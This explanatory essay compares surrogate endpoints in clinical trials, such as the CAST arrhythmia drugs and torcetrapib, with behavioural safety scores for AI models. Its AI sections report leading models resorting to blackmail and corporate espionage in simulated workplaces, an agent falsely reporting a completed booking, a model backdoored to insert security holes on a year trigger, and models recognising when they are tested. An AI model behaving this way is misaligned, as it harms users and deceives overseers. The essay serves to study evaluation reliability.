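# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials as a precedent for behavioural safety metrics in AI

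## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why compare one with an AI safety score?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that patients care about. For example, people take blood pressure drugs to avoid strokes, but a trial can measure their blood pressure within weeks, while counting strokes would take years. A good surrogate gets useful drugs to patients sooner, but if the surrogate is bad, a drug can improve the measurement while more patients die.

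Companies that build AI models face a similar difficulty. They need to know how a model will behave once people and organisations rely on it, including in situations that are rare or that nobody would want to wait for, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. They have to decide whether to release the model before they can observe much of this behaviour, so they run tests and publish scores. The comparison with medicine raises the question of whether those scores are also surrogate endpoints and, if so, how far to trust them.

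### Clinical outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define the medical terms in a joint glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives, and examples include stroke, pain and death. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a healthy or diseased process in the body, or of the body's response to a treatment, such as the level of cholesterol in the blood or the size of a tumour on a scan. The working group adds that a biomarker does not itself measure how a person feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure, for example, is a biomarker, and most people whose blood pressure is high have no symptoms.

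An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to answer a trial's question. A surrogate endpoint substitutes for a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive, because investigators expect it to predict that measure. A blood pressure reading that is just a biomarker in a doctor's office can therefore be a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it as such a substitute.

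The definition of a surrogate can be very specific. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for researchers who publish trials that use surrogate endpoints. It gives the example of a trial that used the average change in daytime systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) two months after patients entered the trial as a surrogate for stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death from any cause.

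Showing that a blood pressure drug prevents strokes takes a large trial that runs for years. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. Over a median follow-up of about four years, 4% of participants had a stroke, and lowering systolic pressure by 5 millimetres of mercury cut the risk of stroke by 13%. At those rates, if a single trial gave 1,000 people a drug that lowered pressure by that much and 1,000 people a placebo, there would be roughly 37 strokes in the drug group and 43 in the placebo group. Chance could easily produce or wipe out a difference that small. But all 2,000 people could have their blood pressure measured in the first few months.

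Blood pressure can serve as a surrogate for stroke because trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering it reduces strokes, as the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains. The agency also allows surrogates where it would be unethical for a trial to wait for the outcome itself. It classifies them by the strength of their evidence as candidate, reasonably likely or validated surrogate endpoints, and only a validated one counts as evidence of benefit without further confirmatory trials. Surrogates were the basis for 45% of the FDA's new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012, and Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and how strictly the term is defined.

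The weak point of a surrogate is that a drug usually does more than one thing. An off-target effect is an effect that a treatment has by a route other than the intended one, and a surrogate that measures only the intended route may miss it. A pill could lower blood pressure as designed and also damage the liver, and blood pressure readings would not show the damage. The FDA warns that even validated surrogates can mislead for this reason. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) recounts the classic case, in which a group of heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular beats after a heart attack but tripled the death rate.

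### What alignment training does

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its general ability. At this stage, the model can continue a chemistry textbook, a computer program or a recipe for poison, because nothing in its training has favoured one over another.

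Alignment training is further training to make a model behave as its developers intend, beyond making it capable. Two methods have been common. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better answer from each of many pairs. The developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model's weights so that the reward model rates its answers more highly. Newer versions replace some of the human comparisons with written principles or another AI's judgement.

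Neither method lets a developer write a rule such as "never deceive the user" directly into the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. After alignment training, a developer therefore has to find out what the training did, much as a drug company has to find out what a new compound does in patients.

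### How a behavioural safety score is made

A behavioural safety score is a number that summarises how often a model behaves well or badly on a set of tests, judged from its outputs. Kaur (2026) describes the usual procedure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Evaluators assemble prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour and score the responses for harmfulness. They compare the result with those of earlier versions of the model or with a fixed threshold, and the developer publishes it as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

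In *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes a task as a single test with a defined input and criteria for success. The model attempts each task several times because its outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic calls each attempt a "trial", which is unrelated to a clinical trial. The evaluators keep a transcript of everything the model wrote and did, and a grader scores the attempt. If the model gives a harmless response in 970 of 1,000 attempts, its harmless response rate is 97%.

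The score depends heavily on the grader, which can be code, a person or another language model. Code is fast and consistent but may fail a good answer because it takes an unexpected form. Anthropic treats human judgement as the gold standard, but people are slow and expensive. A language model with written instructions typically grades open-ended conversation, and people have to check its grades against their own. The instructions matter as much as the choice of grader. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and on how the evaluators try to elicit harm, which threat they have in mind, how they sample and what they count as harmful, so a stricter grader can raise the rate without any change to the model.

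The tests range from questions to elaborate simulations. In the simplest, evaluators ask a model to describe its values or to say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this standard approach may be poorly suited to real deployments, where models increasingly act as agents that use software tools and carry out long tasks rather than only answer questions. Researchers at Anthropic build simulated workplaces where a failure would plausibly do harm, and in earlier scenarios of this type they found leading models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage. When testing an agent, a grader can check what happened as well as what the model wrote. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

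Anthropic also uses an automated behavioural audit to rank its models. It described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on the audit, and later called Claude Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour. A model can do well on one score and poorly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but, when acting as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards used in its products, so the refusal rate applies to the model alone rather than to the whole system that customers use.

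All these scores stand in for how a model behaves once people and organisations rely on it, including in rare and high-stakes situations. The rare situations pose the same problem as the strokes. If a model does something harmful on 1 prompt in 100, the chance that it does nothing harmful on 299 independent prompts is just under 5%, so a clean result on a test of that size is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. Equally strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts. At that rate, a service handling ten million requests a day would produce around a hundred harmful responses a day, if people's requests were like the test prompts.

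Kaur works through an intermediate case, in which evaluators use a test of 520 prompts to distinguish a model that causes harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 from one that does so on 1 in 2,000. The worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to finish the test without a failure, so a result with no failures is almost no evidence either way. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has acknowledged that it remains hard to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably before release.

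AI safety scores also have a complication that blood pressure readings do not, which is evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines this as an AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

### What researchers can measure inside a model

A model's internal computation can be measured as well as its outputs. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the model can record all of them, which neuroscientists cannot do for a living brain. Working out what the numbers mean is harder than recording them.

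Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron, a single unit in the network, whose activation is large whenever the model reads the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If turning this activation up or down also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to conclude that the neuron represents blue. Most neurons respond less neatly, and many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that may spread over many neurons and that ideally correspond to one concept each. Automated methods now extract millions of candidate features from a model, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may play no real part in its computation.

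A probe is a more targeted tool, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. To build one for false statements, they would run the model on many sentences that people had labelled true or false, record the activations *a* for each sentence, and fit a weighted sum *w·a + b* that is positive for false sentences and negative for true ones. They would then test it on sentences not used in the fitting. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without its reading playing any role in the illness.

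Researchers intervene to find out whether the model uses the information. They change an activation while the model is running, or delete a component, and see what happens to the output. Turning the neuron up or down in the "blue" example is an intervention. Barez and colleagues use "mechanistic" only for research that involves both examining the model's internals and using interventions to support causal claims.

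An internal measure is any number that comes from a model's activations or weights instead of its outputs. It would be a mechanistic endpoint if someone used it to judge whether alignment training had achieved its aim. Some published figures already use internal evidence. According to cheema, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a score of 6 meant that the readouts linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

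It is hard to know whether a reading like this is right, because nobody knows the correct answer for an ordinary model. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a test model to have a known flaw, so that they can check a detection method's results against it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model learned to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024.

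### The comparison

Some writers already treat AI tests as stand-ins for outcomes. Kaur applies the medical principle that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population where people will rely on it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to tests of language-model products. A 2026 conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, points out that developers use surrogate metrics to train AI systems as well as to judge them. A correlation between a metric and its target doesn't show that the target will keep improving as developers optimise the metric further.

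Comparing alignment training to the drug goes a step further. This argument by analogy rests on four pairings.

| In medicine | In AI | What the pairing claims |
|---|---|---|
| A drug | Alignment training | Both are interventions that people use to change later outcomes, and both may have effects that nobody intended |
| A surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | A behavioural safety score, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses | An improvement in the measurement predicts an improvement in what matters |
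| A clinical outcome, such as stroke | Conduct in use | This is what people care about, and it is too slow, rare or dangerous to wait for |
| A biological mechanism | A model's internal computation | Knowing how the intervention works helps to predict effects that the measurement misses |

Each row is a claim that needs testing, and one can fail while the others hold. For instance, alignment training might resemble a drug in every useful respect, but a model's internal computation might still predict its behaviour poorly.

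## How have drugs improved a marker while patients did worse, and how common is it?

The case for caution about surrogate endpoints rests mostly on a few trials whose results were the opposite of what nearly everyone expected. Some provide very strong evidence, others much weaker. In several, nobody has established why the patients died.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats often cause few or no symptoms, but in the 1980s cardiologists had good reason to fear that they led to sudden death. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, estimates that 8 to 15% of people who recover from a heart attack die within the next year. About half of those deaths are sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm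 fails, and patients with ventricular arrhythmias are at higher risk. The drugs encainide and flecainide effectively suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives.

Doctors acted on this reasoning before anyone had tested it. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, estimate that more than 250,000 Americans a year took the two drugs after a heart attack. Doctors had little direct evidence that the reasoning was right. Among drugs that act on heart rhythm, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths in these patients, and beta-blockers have several other effects that might explain the reduction.

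CAST's design and its rules for stopping early both favoured the drugs. The investigators enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and first tested whether any of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. One did in about three-quarters of patients. The investigators then randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo, so nobody could blame a poor result on patients whose extra beats had resisted treatment. The biostatistician David DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that the stopping rules set a formal statistical boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm.

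In 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Deaths from all causes were 2.4 times as common on the drugs. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports that deaths from arrhythmia were 3.6 times as common in the preliminary results. In the final results they were about 2.6 times as common. The frequent claim that the drugs tripled the death rate is a fair summary of the deaths from arrhythmia, but it overstates the rise in deaths from all causes.

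A doctor who prescribed these drugs would have had almost no chance of noticing the harm, because each death would have looked like a result of the disease being treated. About 8% of the treated patients died in ten months, and doctors already expected 8 to 15% of heart attack survivors to die within a year. Only comparison with a placebo group showed that more than half of the treated patients who died would probably have lived without the drugs. If everyone who took the drugs had been like the patients in the trial, 250,000 users would have meant roughly 12,000 extra deaths over ten months. This estimate is only an illustration, because patients outside the trial may have differed from those in it.

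The two groups had similar rates of nonlethal events: fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms. A trial that counted these events but not deaths would have found the drugs harmless.

The investigators said they did not know how the drugs killed people. Faulty heart rhythms did not explain all the extra deaths, since 17 patients on the drugs died of other heart problems, compared with 5 on placebo. Most of the 17 died of shock after another heart attack. The drugs may have left damaged hearts less able to survive a new attack. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and to muscle still short of blood.

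The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, after they had stopped the other two, but they ended that study early as well. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that patients on moricizine had an excess of cardiac deaths in their first two weeks of treatment, and that the drug had little chance of showing a survival benefit later.

How widely the CAST result applies is still disputed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts that flecainide is dangerous after a heart attack but argues that guidelines then barred it for patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm. Doctors may therefore have overgeneralised twice, first by assuming that suppressing extra beats would improve survival, and then by applying CAST's result to kinds of patients it had not studied.

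### Torcetrapib, epoetin and venetoclax

Cholesterol had a far better record as a surrogate than extra heartbeats. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises a talk on that record by Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington. Early treatments lowered LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, by about 10% and had no overall effect on survival across 50 trials. Statins lowered it by about 30%, and researchers began to see that these larger reductions predicted better survival.

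Unlike a statin, torcetrapib blocked a protein that transfers cholesterol between particles in the blood, which lowered LDL and raised HDL, the "good" kind. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the decisive trial, ILLUMINATE, which gave 15,067 patients either the statin atorvastatin alone or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen 72.1% from its starting level, and LDL had fallen 24.9%.

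The trial ended early because patients on torcetrapib were dying at a higher rate, even though the drug looked excellent on those numbers. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58, meaning that at any given time a patient on torcetrapib was about 58% more likely to die than one on atorvastatin alone. The 95% confidence interval for this increase ran from 14% to 119%, so the size of the harm is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, were 25% more likely.

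Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and changed the levels of several salts and of aldosterone, a hormone that helps control them. The rise in blood pressure was probably too small to account for all the deaths. Based on the trials Adler and colleagues pooled, it might increase strokes by about 16%, and blood pressure predicts deaths less well than it predicts strokes. Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death among treated patients whose potassium had fallen most or whose bicarbonate had risen most. This is consistent with the drug's effects on salts and hormones contributing to the deaths, but they made the comparison after seeing the results, so it isn't proof. They concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

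Researchers had made the most explicit prediction in the case of epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. People with kidney failure become anaemic because their kidneys no longer make enough of this hormone. Epoetin raises their hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. A standard dose brought it partway back to normal, and a trial with 1,233 patients tested whether a higher dose that brought it fully to normal would help them live longer.

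In Fleming's account, each 10-point increase in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death in both the high-dose and standard-dose groups. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so it should have cut deaths by at least 25%. Instead, Fleming and Powers report that the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher on the high dose, with 38 more patients dying or having a heart attack. Survival was also worse in other trials of aggressive treatment with drugs of this type, at least partly because the drugs promoted blood clots and strokes.

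Patients with more red cells did better within each group, but the group with more red cells on average did worse. This is probably because healthier patients responded better to the hormone and would have had higher hematocrits and longer lives at any dose. If the high dose added a risk of clots for everyone who took it, only a comparison between the two randomised groups could reveal that risk, because all the high-dose patients shared it.

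Cancer researchers have the same problem with progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. A recent example is the BELLINI trial of venetoclax in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The investigators recruited 291 patients whose myeloma had come back or resisted treatment. All received two standard drugs. Two-thirds also received venetoclax, and the rest received a placebo.

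*Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that median progression-free survival, the surrogate endpoint, was 23.4 months in multiple myeloma patients given venetoclax and 11.4 months in those given placebo. But by March 2019, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%), according to The Hospitalist (2019). The FDA warned doctors about using the drug for myeloma and halted enrolment in myeloma trials of it. The ASCO Post's *Venetoclax Added to Bortezomib Plus Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* attributes the excess deaths to infections. Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progression, but venetoclax delayed progression in so many patients that the result still strongly favoured it.

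BELLINI is weaker evidence of harm than CAST. In the final analysis, at a median follow-up of almost four years, the hazard ratio for death was 1.19, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.77. Chance could easily produce that result, and the data are also compatible with a modest benefit. The trial does show that venetoclax doubled the time to progression with no detectable gain in survival. Kumar and colleagues advise against using it in the general population of patients with relapsed or resistant myeloma.

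There are many other examples. The ones below come from Fleming's talk, two slide presentations by DeMets (the one on CAST and *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*), and two reviews, *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) and *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022).

| Treatment | What happened to the marker | What happened to patients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
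| Sodium fluoride for osteoporosis | Bone density in the spine rose by 35% | 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo | DeMets |
| High-dose diethylstilbestrol for prostate cancer | Tumours shrank more and progressed later | Worse survival than on a low dose or placebo, almost certainly because the drug damages the heart | Ellenberg |
| Beta-carotene | Its level in the blood rose | More deaths from lung cancer | DeMets |
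| Milrinone for severe heart failure | The heart pumped more blood | More deaths | Institute of Medicine |
| Rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes | Blood glucose fell | More hospital admissions for heart failure and possibly more heart attacks | Ciani and colleagues |

The fluoride result is striking because doctors expect denser bones to break less often, but the women who took fluoride had much denser bones that broke more often. Milrinone differs slightly because it also improved patients' symptoms and ability to exercise. Those are clinical outcomes in their own right, but they did not predict the drug's effect on survival.

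### Four patterns of failure

In 1996 Fleming and DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead. Separating them is useful because they lead to different mistakes, and one of the four makes a good drug look useless.

A marker can track a disease without being part of what causes the harm. Fleming and Powers give the example of pregnant women with HIV. A woman with a low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks, is more likely to pass the infection to her baby. A drug called interleukin-2 raises CD4 counts, but it would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's body drives both the low count and the risk of transmission. Fleming and Powers argue this from biology and cite no trial of it. They make the same point about prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in the blood to detect prostate cancer. The tumour causes the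 symptoms and deaths, and PSA is a by-product, so it can be a good warning sign and still be a poor guide to whether a drug is helping.

A marker can also fail when a disease does its damage by several routes and the treatment blocks only the one the marker reflects. Fleming and Powers illustrate this with a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. The Smith-Kline Beecham vaccine produced more antibodies against two of the bacterium's proteins than the Aventis Pasteur vaccine did, but it prevented only 58% of cases, compared with 85%. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine contained additional components of the bacterium, and the most likely explanation is that these provoked immune responses the two antibody tests did not measure. A health authority that relied on those tests would have bought the less effective vaccine.

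A trial that relies on a marker can also miss a real benefit, if the treatment helps by a route that the marker doesn't measure. Chronic granulomatous disease is an inherited condition in which immune cells fail to kill certain bacteria, so children with it suffer repeated serious infections. Researchers hoped that gamma-interferon, a protein that stimulates the immune system, would restore the killing. They considered using a laboratory measure of bacterial killing as the main endpoint, because it would have allowed a smaller, shorter trial and they disliked the idea of giving half the children three placebo injections a week. But they worried that the measure might mislead them, so they planned a 12-month trial that counted infections.

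Gamma-interferon reduced serious infections by about 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. If the researchers had relied on the laboratory measure, they would have abandoned an effective drug. Fleming guessed that the drug might have increased killing by too little for the test to detect, or might have helped antibiotics get into cells. DeMets describes a milder version of the same error in a trial of tight glucose control that followed 1,441 people with diabetes for an average of six years. At first, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, a marker of eye damage, seemed to worsen under tight control. Longer follow-up showed that tight control clearly reduced vision loss.

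In the last pattern, the marker lies on the causal path and the drug improves it, but the drug also has off-target effects that the marker does not reflect. Fleming puts the CAST drugs, torcetrapib and high-dose epoetin in this group. Direct evidence supports this for epoetin, which promotes clots. For the other two, the classification is closer to an inference by elimination. The CAST investigators could not explain the deaths, and Barter and colleagues wrote that they had evidence of an off-target effect of torcetrapib but could not rule out harm from blocking the target itself. If blocking the target caused the harm, a drug without the off-target effects would have been dangerous too. A company deciding whether to try another drug against the same target needs to know which explanation is right, but it cannot learn this from a trial that measures only the marker and deaths.

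Fleming and Powers add that even when a marker captures the main way a disease causes harm, researchers may not know how large a change patients need, or how early they need it. Doctors give clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack to reopen the blocked artery. In one trial, reteplase had restored full blood flow in 60% of patients after 90 minutes, compared with 45% for an older drug, alteplase. Reteplase should therefore have saved more lives, but in a trial with 15,000 patients the death rates were nearly the same, at 7.43% with reteplase and 7.22% with alteplase. Researchers then looked again at the blood flow data and saw that at 30 minutes only 27% of patients on reteplase had full flow, compared with 39% on alteplase. The first half hour may have mattered most, but researchers didn't know that when they chose the later time points.

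### How typical are these cases?

All the examples so far are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often surrogates fail. DeMets's presentations cover mostly failures, and nobody writes a review of the drugs that lowered a marker and then helped patients about as much as expected. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need a group of trials or drugs chosen without regard to their results.

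Ciani and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported benefits more than 40% larger than trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients (a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46). If trials of the second type typically found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad result by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), this ratio would mean that the surrogate trials typically found a cut of about 45% (an odds ratio of about 0.55). The confidence interval is wide, from 1.05 to 2.04, so the surrogate trials may exaggerate the benefit only slightly or by about a factor of two.

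This is evidence of inflation, but it is little evidence about reversals like CAST. The comparison is also between different trials, not between two measurements in the same trial, so differences in treatments or patients could explain part of the gap. A large effect on a marker isn't misleading if readers know how to convert it into an effect on patients. For example, a drug can cut blood pressure a lot and strokes modestly, and a doctor who knows the usual ratio will not be fooled. But few trial reports help with the conversion. In a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, 107 used a surrogate as their main endpoint, and only about a third of those discussed whether it had been validated.

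Cancer drugs provide a more direct count, because regulators often approve them on surrogate endpoints and companies sometimes measure survival later. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 36 drugs that the FDA approved on this basis. After a median of 4.4 years, 18 had failed to improve overall survival in randomised trials, and the effect of another 13 was still unknown. The other five had a demonstrated survival gain, making up 14% of all the drugs and 22% of those with a known result. In a separate analysis of 47 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between April 2014 and February 2016, 19% of the therapies had shown better survival when the agency approved them.

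These results are poor, but they don't mean that half of the drugs were harmful. A drug that fails to lengthen life may still delay symptoms, and the counts don't separate drugs that did nothing from drugs that killed people. Survival gains are also hard to detect in some cancers, because patients whose disease progresses move on to other treatments, and several rounds of these can obscure the first drug's effect. The counts are also old and cover only cancer, where regulators have been unusually willing to accept surrogates. The FDA based two-thirds of its cancer approvals between 2009 and 2014 on them.

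Surrogates are also easily blamed for errors caused by chance in small trials. Olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, won accelerated approval after an early trial in which it delayed progression by 2.5 months and patients taking it lived 11.8 months longer, an unprecedented gain for that disease. A larger trial then found no improvement in survival, and the drug left the market in 2019. A rule against surrogates would not have prevented the mistake, because the early trial had measured survival itself. Atezolizumab for advanced bladder cancer is a clearer example of a surrogate misleading. The FDA approved it because tumours responded in a trial with no comparison group, but a later randomised trial found no gain in survival, and the approval for that use ended.

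The known failures may also understate the problem, because a failure is discovered only if someone runs a trial that measures the outcome. Without CAST, nobody would have known about the harm from encainide and flecainide, and for 13 of the 36 cancer drugs nobody yet knew whether they extended survival. Rosiglitazone was on the market for about ten years before combined analyses and a large trial raised serious doubts about its effects on the heart.

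Fleming and Powers point out that surrogates slow the discovery of such harms, because the small, short trials they allow collect less information about rare or delayed effects. Their example is natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that received accelerated approval from the FDA because it reduced relapses in short trials. After it reached the market, doctors found that it could cause a rare and often fatal brain infection. Whether the drug was worth that risk depended on whether it kept patients from losing the ability to walk, which the approval trials had not measured.

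### Surrogates that worked

Some surrogates are well supported. Blood pressure has the best evidence, which took a great deal of data to establish. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee considered trials with about 500,000 patients in total. Across those trials, the more a drug lowered systolic pressure, the more it tended to reduce major cardiovascular events. The analysis covered several drug classes separately, including diuretics and beta-blockers, because each might have had its own off-target effects. Torcetrapib shows why this was necessary. Reductions in cholesterol had predicted the benefits of statins, and researchers then used the same marker for torcetrapib, which worked differently. Fleming calls this step "bridging" and regards it as one of the main hazards of surrogates.

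Even blood pressure is a good surrogate for only some outcomes. Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. They also accept HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, as a validated surrogate for the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels. But HbA1c has repeatedly failed to predict how treatments affect heart attacks and deaths. The clearest case is the ACCORD trial, where more aggressive treatment lowered HbA1c by an extra percentage point and increased deaths.

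In HIV, CD4 counts predict which patients will become ill, but Ellenberg reports a large placebo-controlled trial in which the drug zidovudine changed the counts of people without symptoms without affecting how many of them progressed or died. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been a better surrogate. Fleming thought that a treatment that kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients with very low CD4 counts would probably reduce AIDS-related illness and death. He was less sure about people with recent infections, whose disease develops over a much longer period, though a surrogate would save the most time in those patients.

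Validated surrogates were still relatively rare when Fleming and Powers reviewed the field. They sorted 21 indirect measures, many of them commonly used as main endpoints in large trials, by the strength of the evidence. They counted 5 as validated for particular treatments and diseases and 3 as reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The other 13, including CD4 counts, hematocrit and PSA, had been established only as correlates.

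One of the validated measures is the return of colon cancer after surgery and chemotherapy. Across 18 randomised trials, treatments that delayed or prevented recurrence improved survival roughly in proportion. Fleming said of this success that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". With surgery alone, about half of the patients whose cancer has spread to their lymph nodes will have a recurrence and die within five years. Recurrence is so close to death in the course of the disease that measuring recurrence instead of death shortens a trial only modestly.

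## How does medicine decide that a surrogate can be trusted?

Most of the measures that Fleming and Powers reviewed were only correlates, meaning that patients with better readings tended to have better outcomes. Many doctors would have thought that was enough to rely on them. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have been working out what else a surrogate needs. One approach tests whether the surrogate accounts for a treatment's entire effect on the outcome within a trial. The other, which is now standard, tests whether treatments' effects on the surrogate have predicted their effects on the outcome across many trials.

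### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the conditions that Prentice derived from this definition. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The treatment has to affect both S and Y, S has to help predict Y, and the following equation has to hold:

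P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

This equation is the Prentice criterion. It means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help you predict the outcome. If blood pressure meets the criterion as a surrogate for stroke, two patients with a systolic pressure of 130 have the same risk of stroke, even if one is on a drug and the other is on a placebo. If the drug also promotes clots, the patient taking it has a higher risk at the same blood pressure, so blood pressure does not meet the criterion.

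Buyse and Molenberghs test the criterion on a trial of interferon-alpha for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that causes gradual loss of sight. The outcome was a loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was a loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful. Of the 87 patients who took it, 47 (54%) lost at least three lines, compared with 39 of the 103 on placebo (38%). Splitting the patients by their six-month result gives these figures.

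| Result at six months | Lost three lines by one year, on placebo | Lost three lines by one year, on interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost at least two lines | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

If the criterion held exactly, the two percentages in each row would be equal, apart from chance variation. They are nearly equal in the bottom row. In the top row the interferon patients did worse, but only 18 people in that row lost three lines, and a test across both rows showed no significant difference between the treatments (p = 0.34).

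Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the surrogate meets the criterion, which requires the difference to be zero. Almost any surrogate would appear to pass in a small enough trial. The criterion can therefore rule out a surrogate when a clear difference remains within the rows, but it can't establish that a surrogate is good.

The second difficulty is confounding, which more patients would not fix. The investigators randomly assigned the treatments, but not the number of lines each patient lost. Patients who lost two lines on placebo may have had more aggressive disease than patients who lost two lines because interferon harmed them. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomising the treatment removes confounding between treatment and outcome but not between surrogate and outcome. It adds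 that the criterion requires that the treatment have no direct effect on the outcome and no effect through an unmeasured variable. Investigators can rarely be confident that either condition holds.

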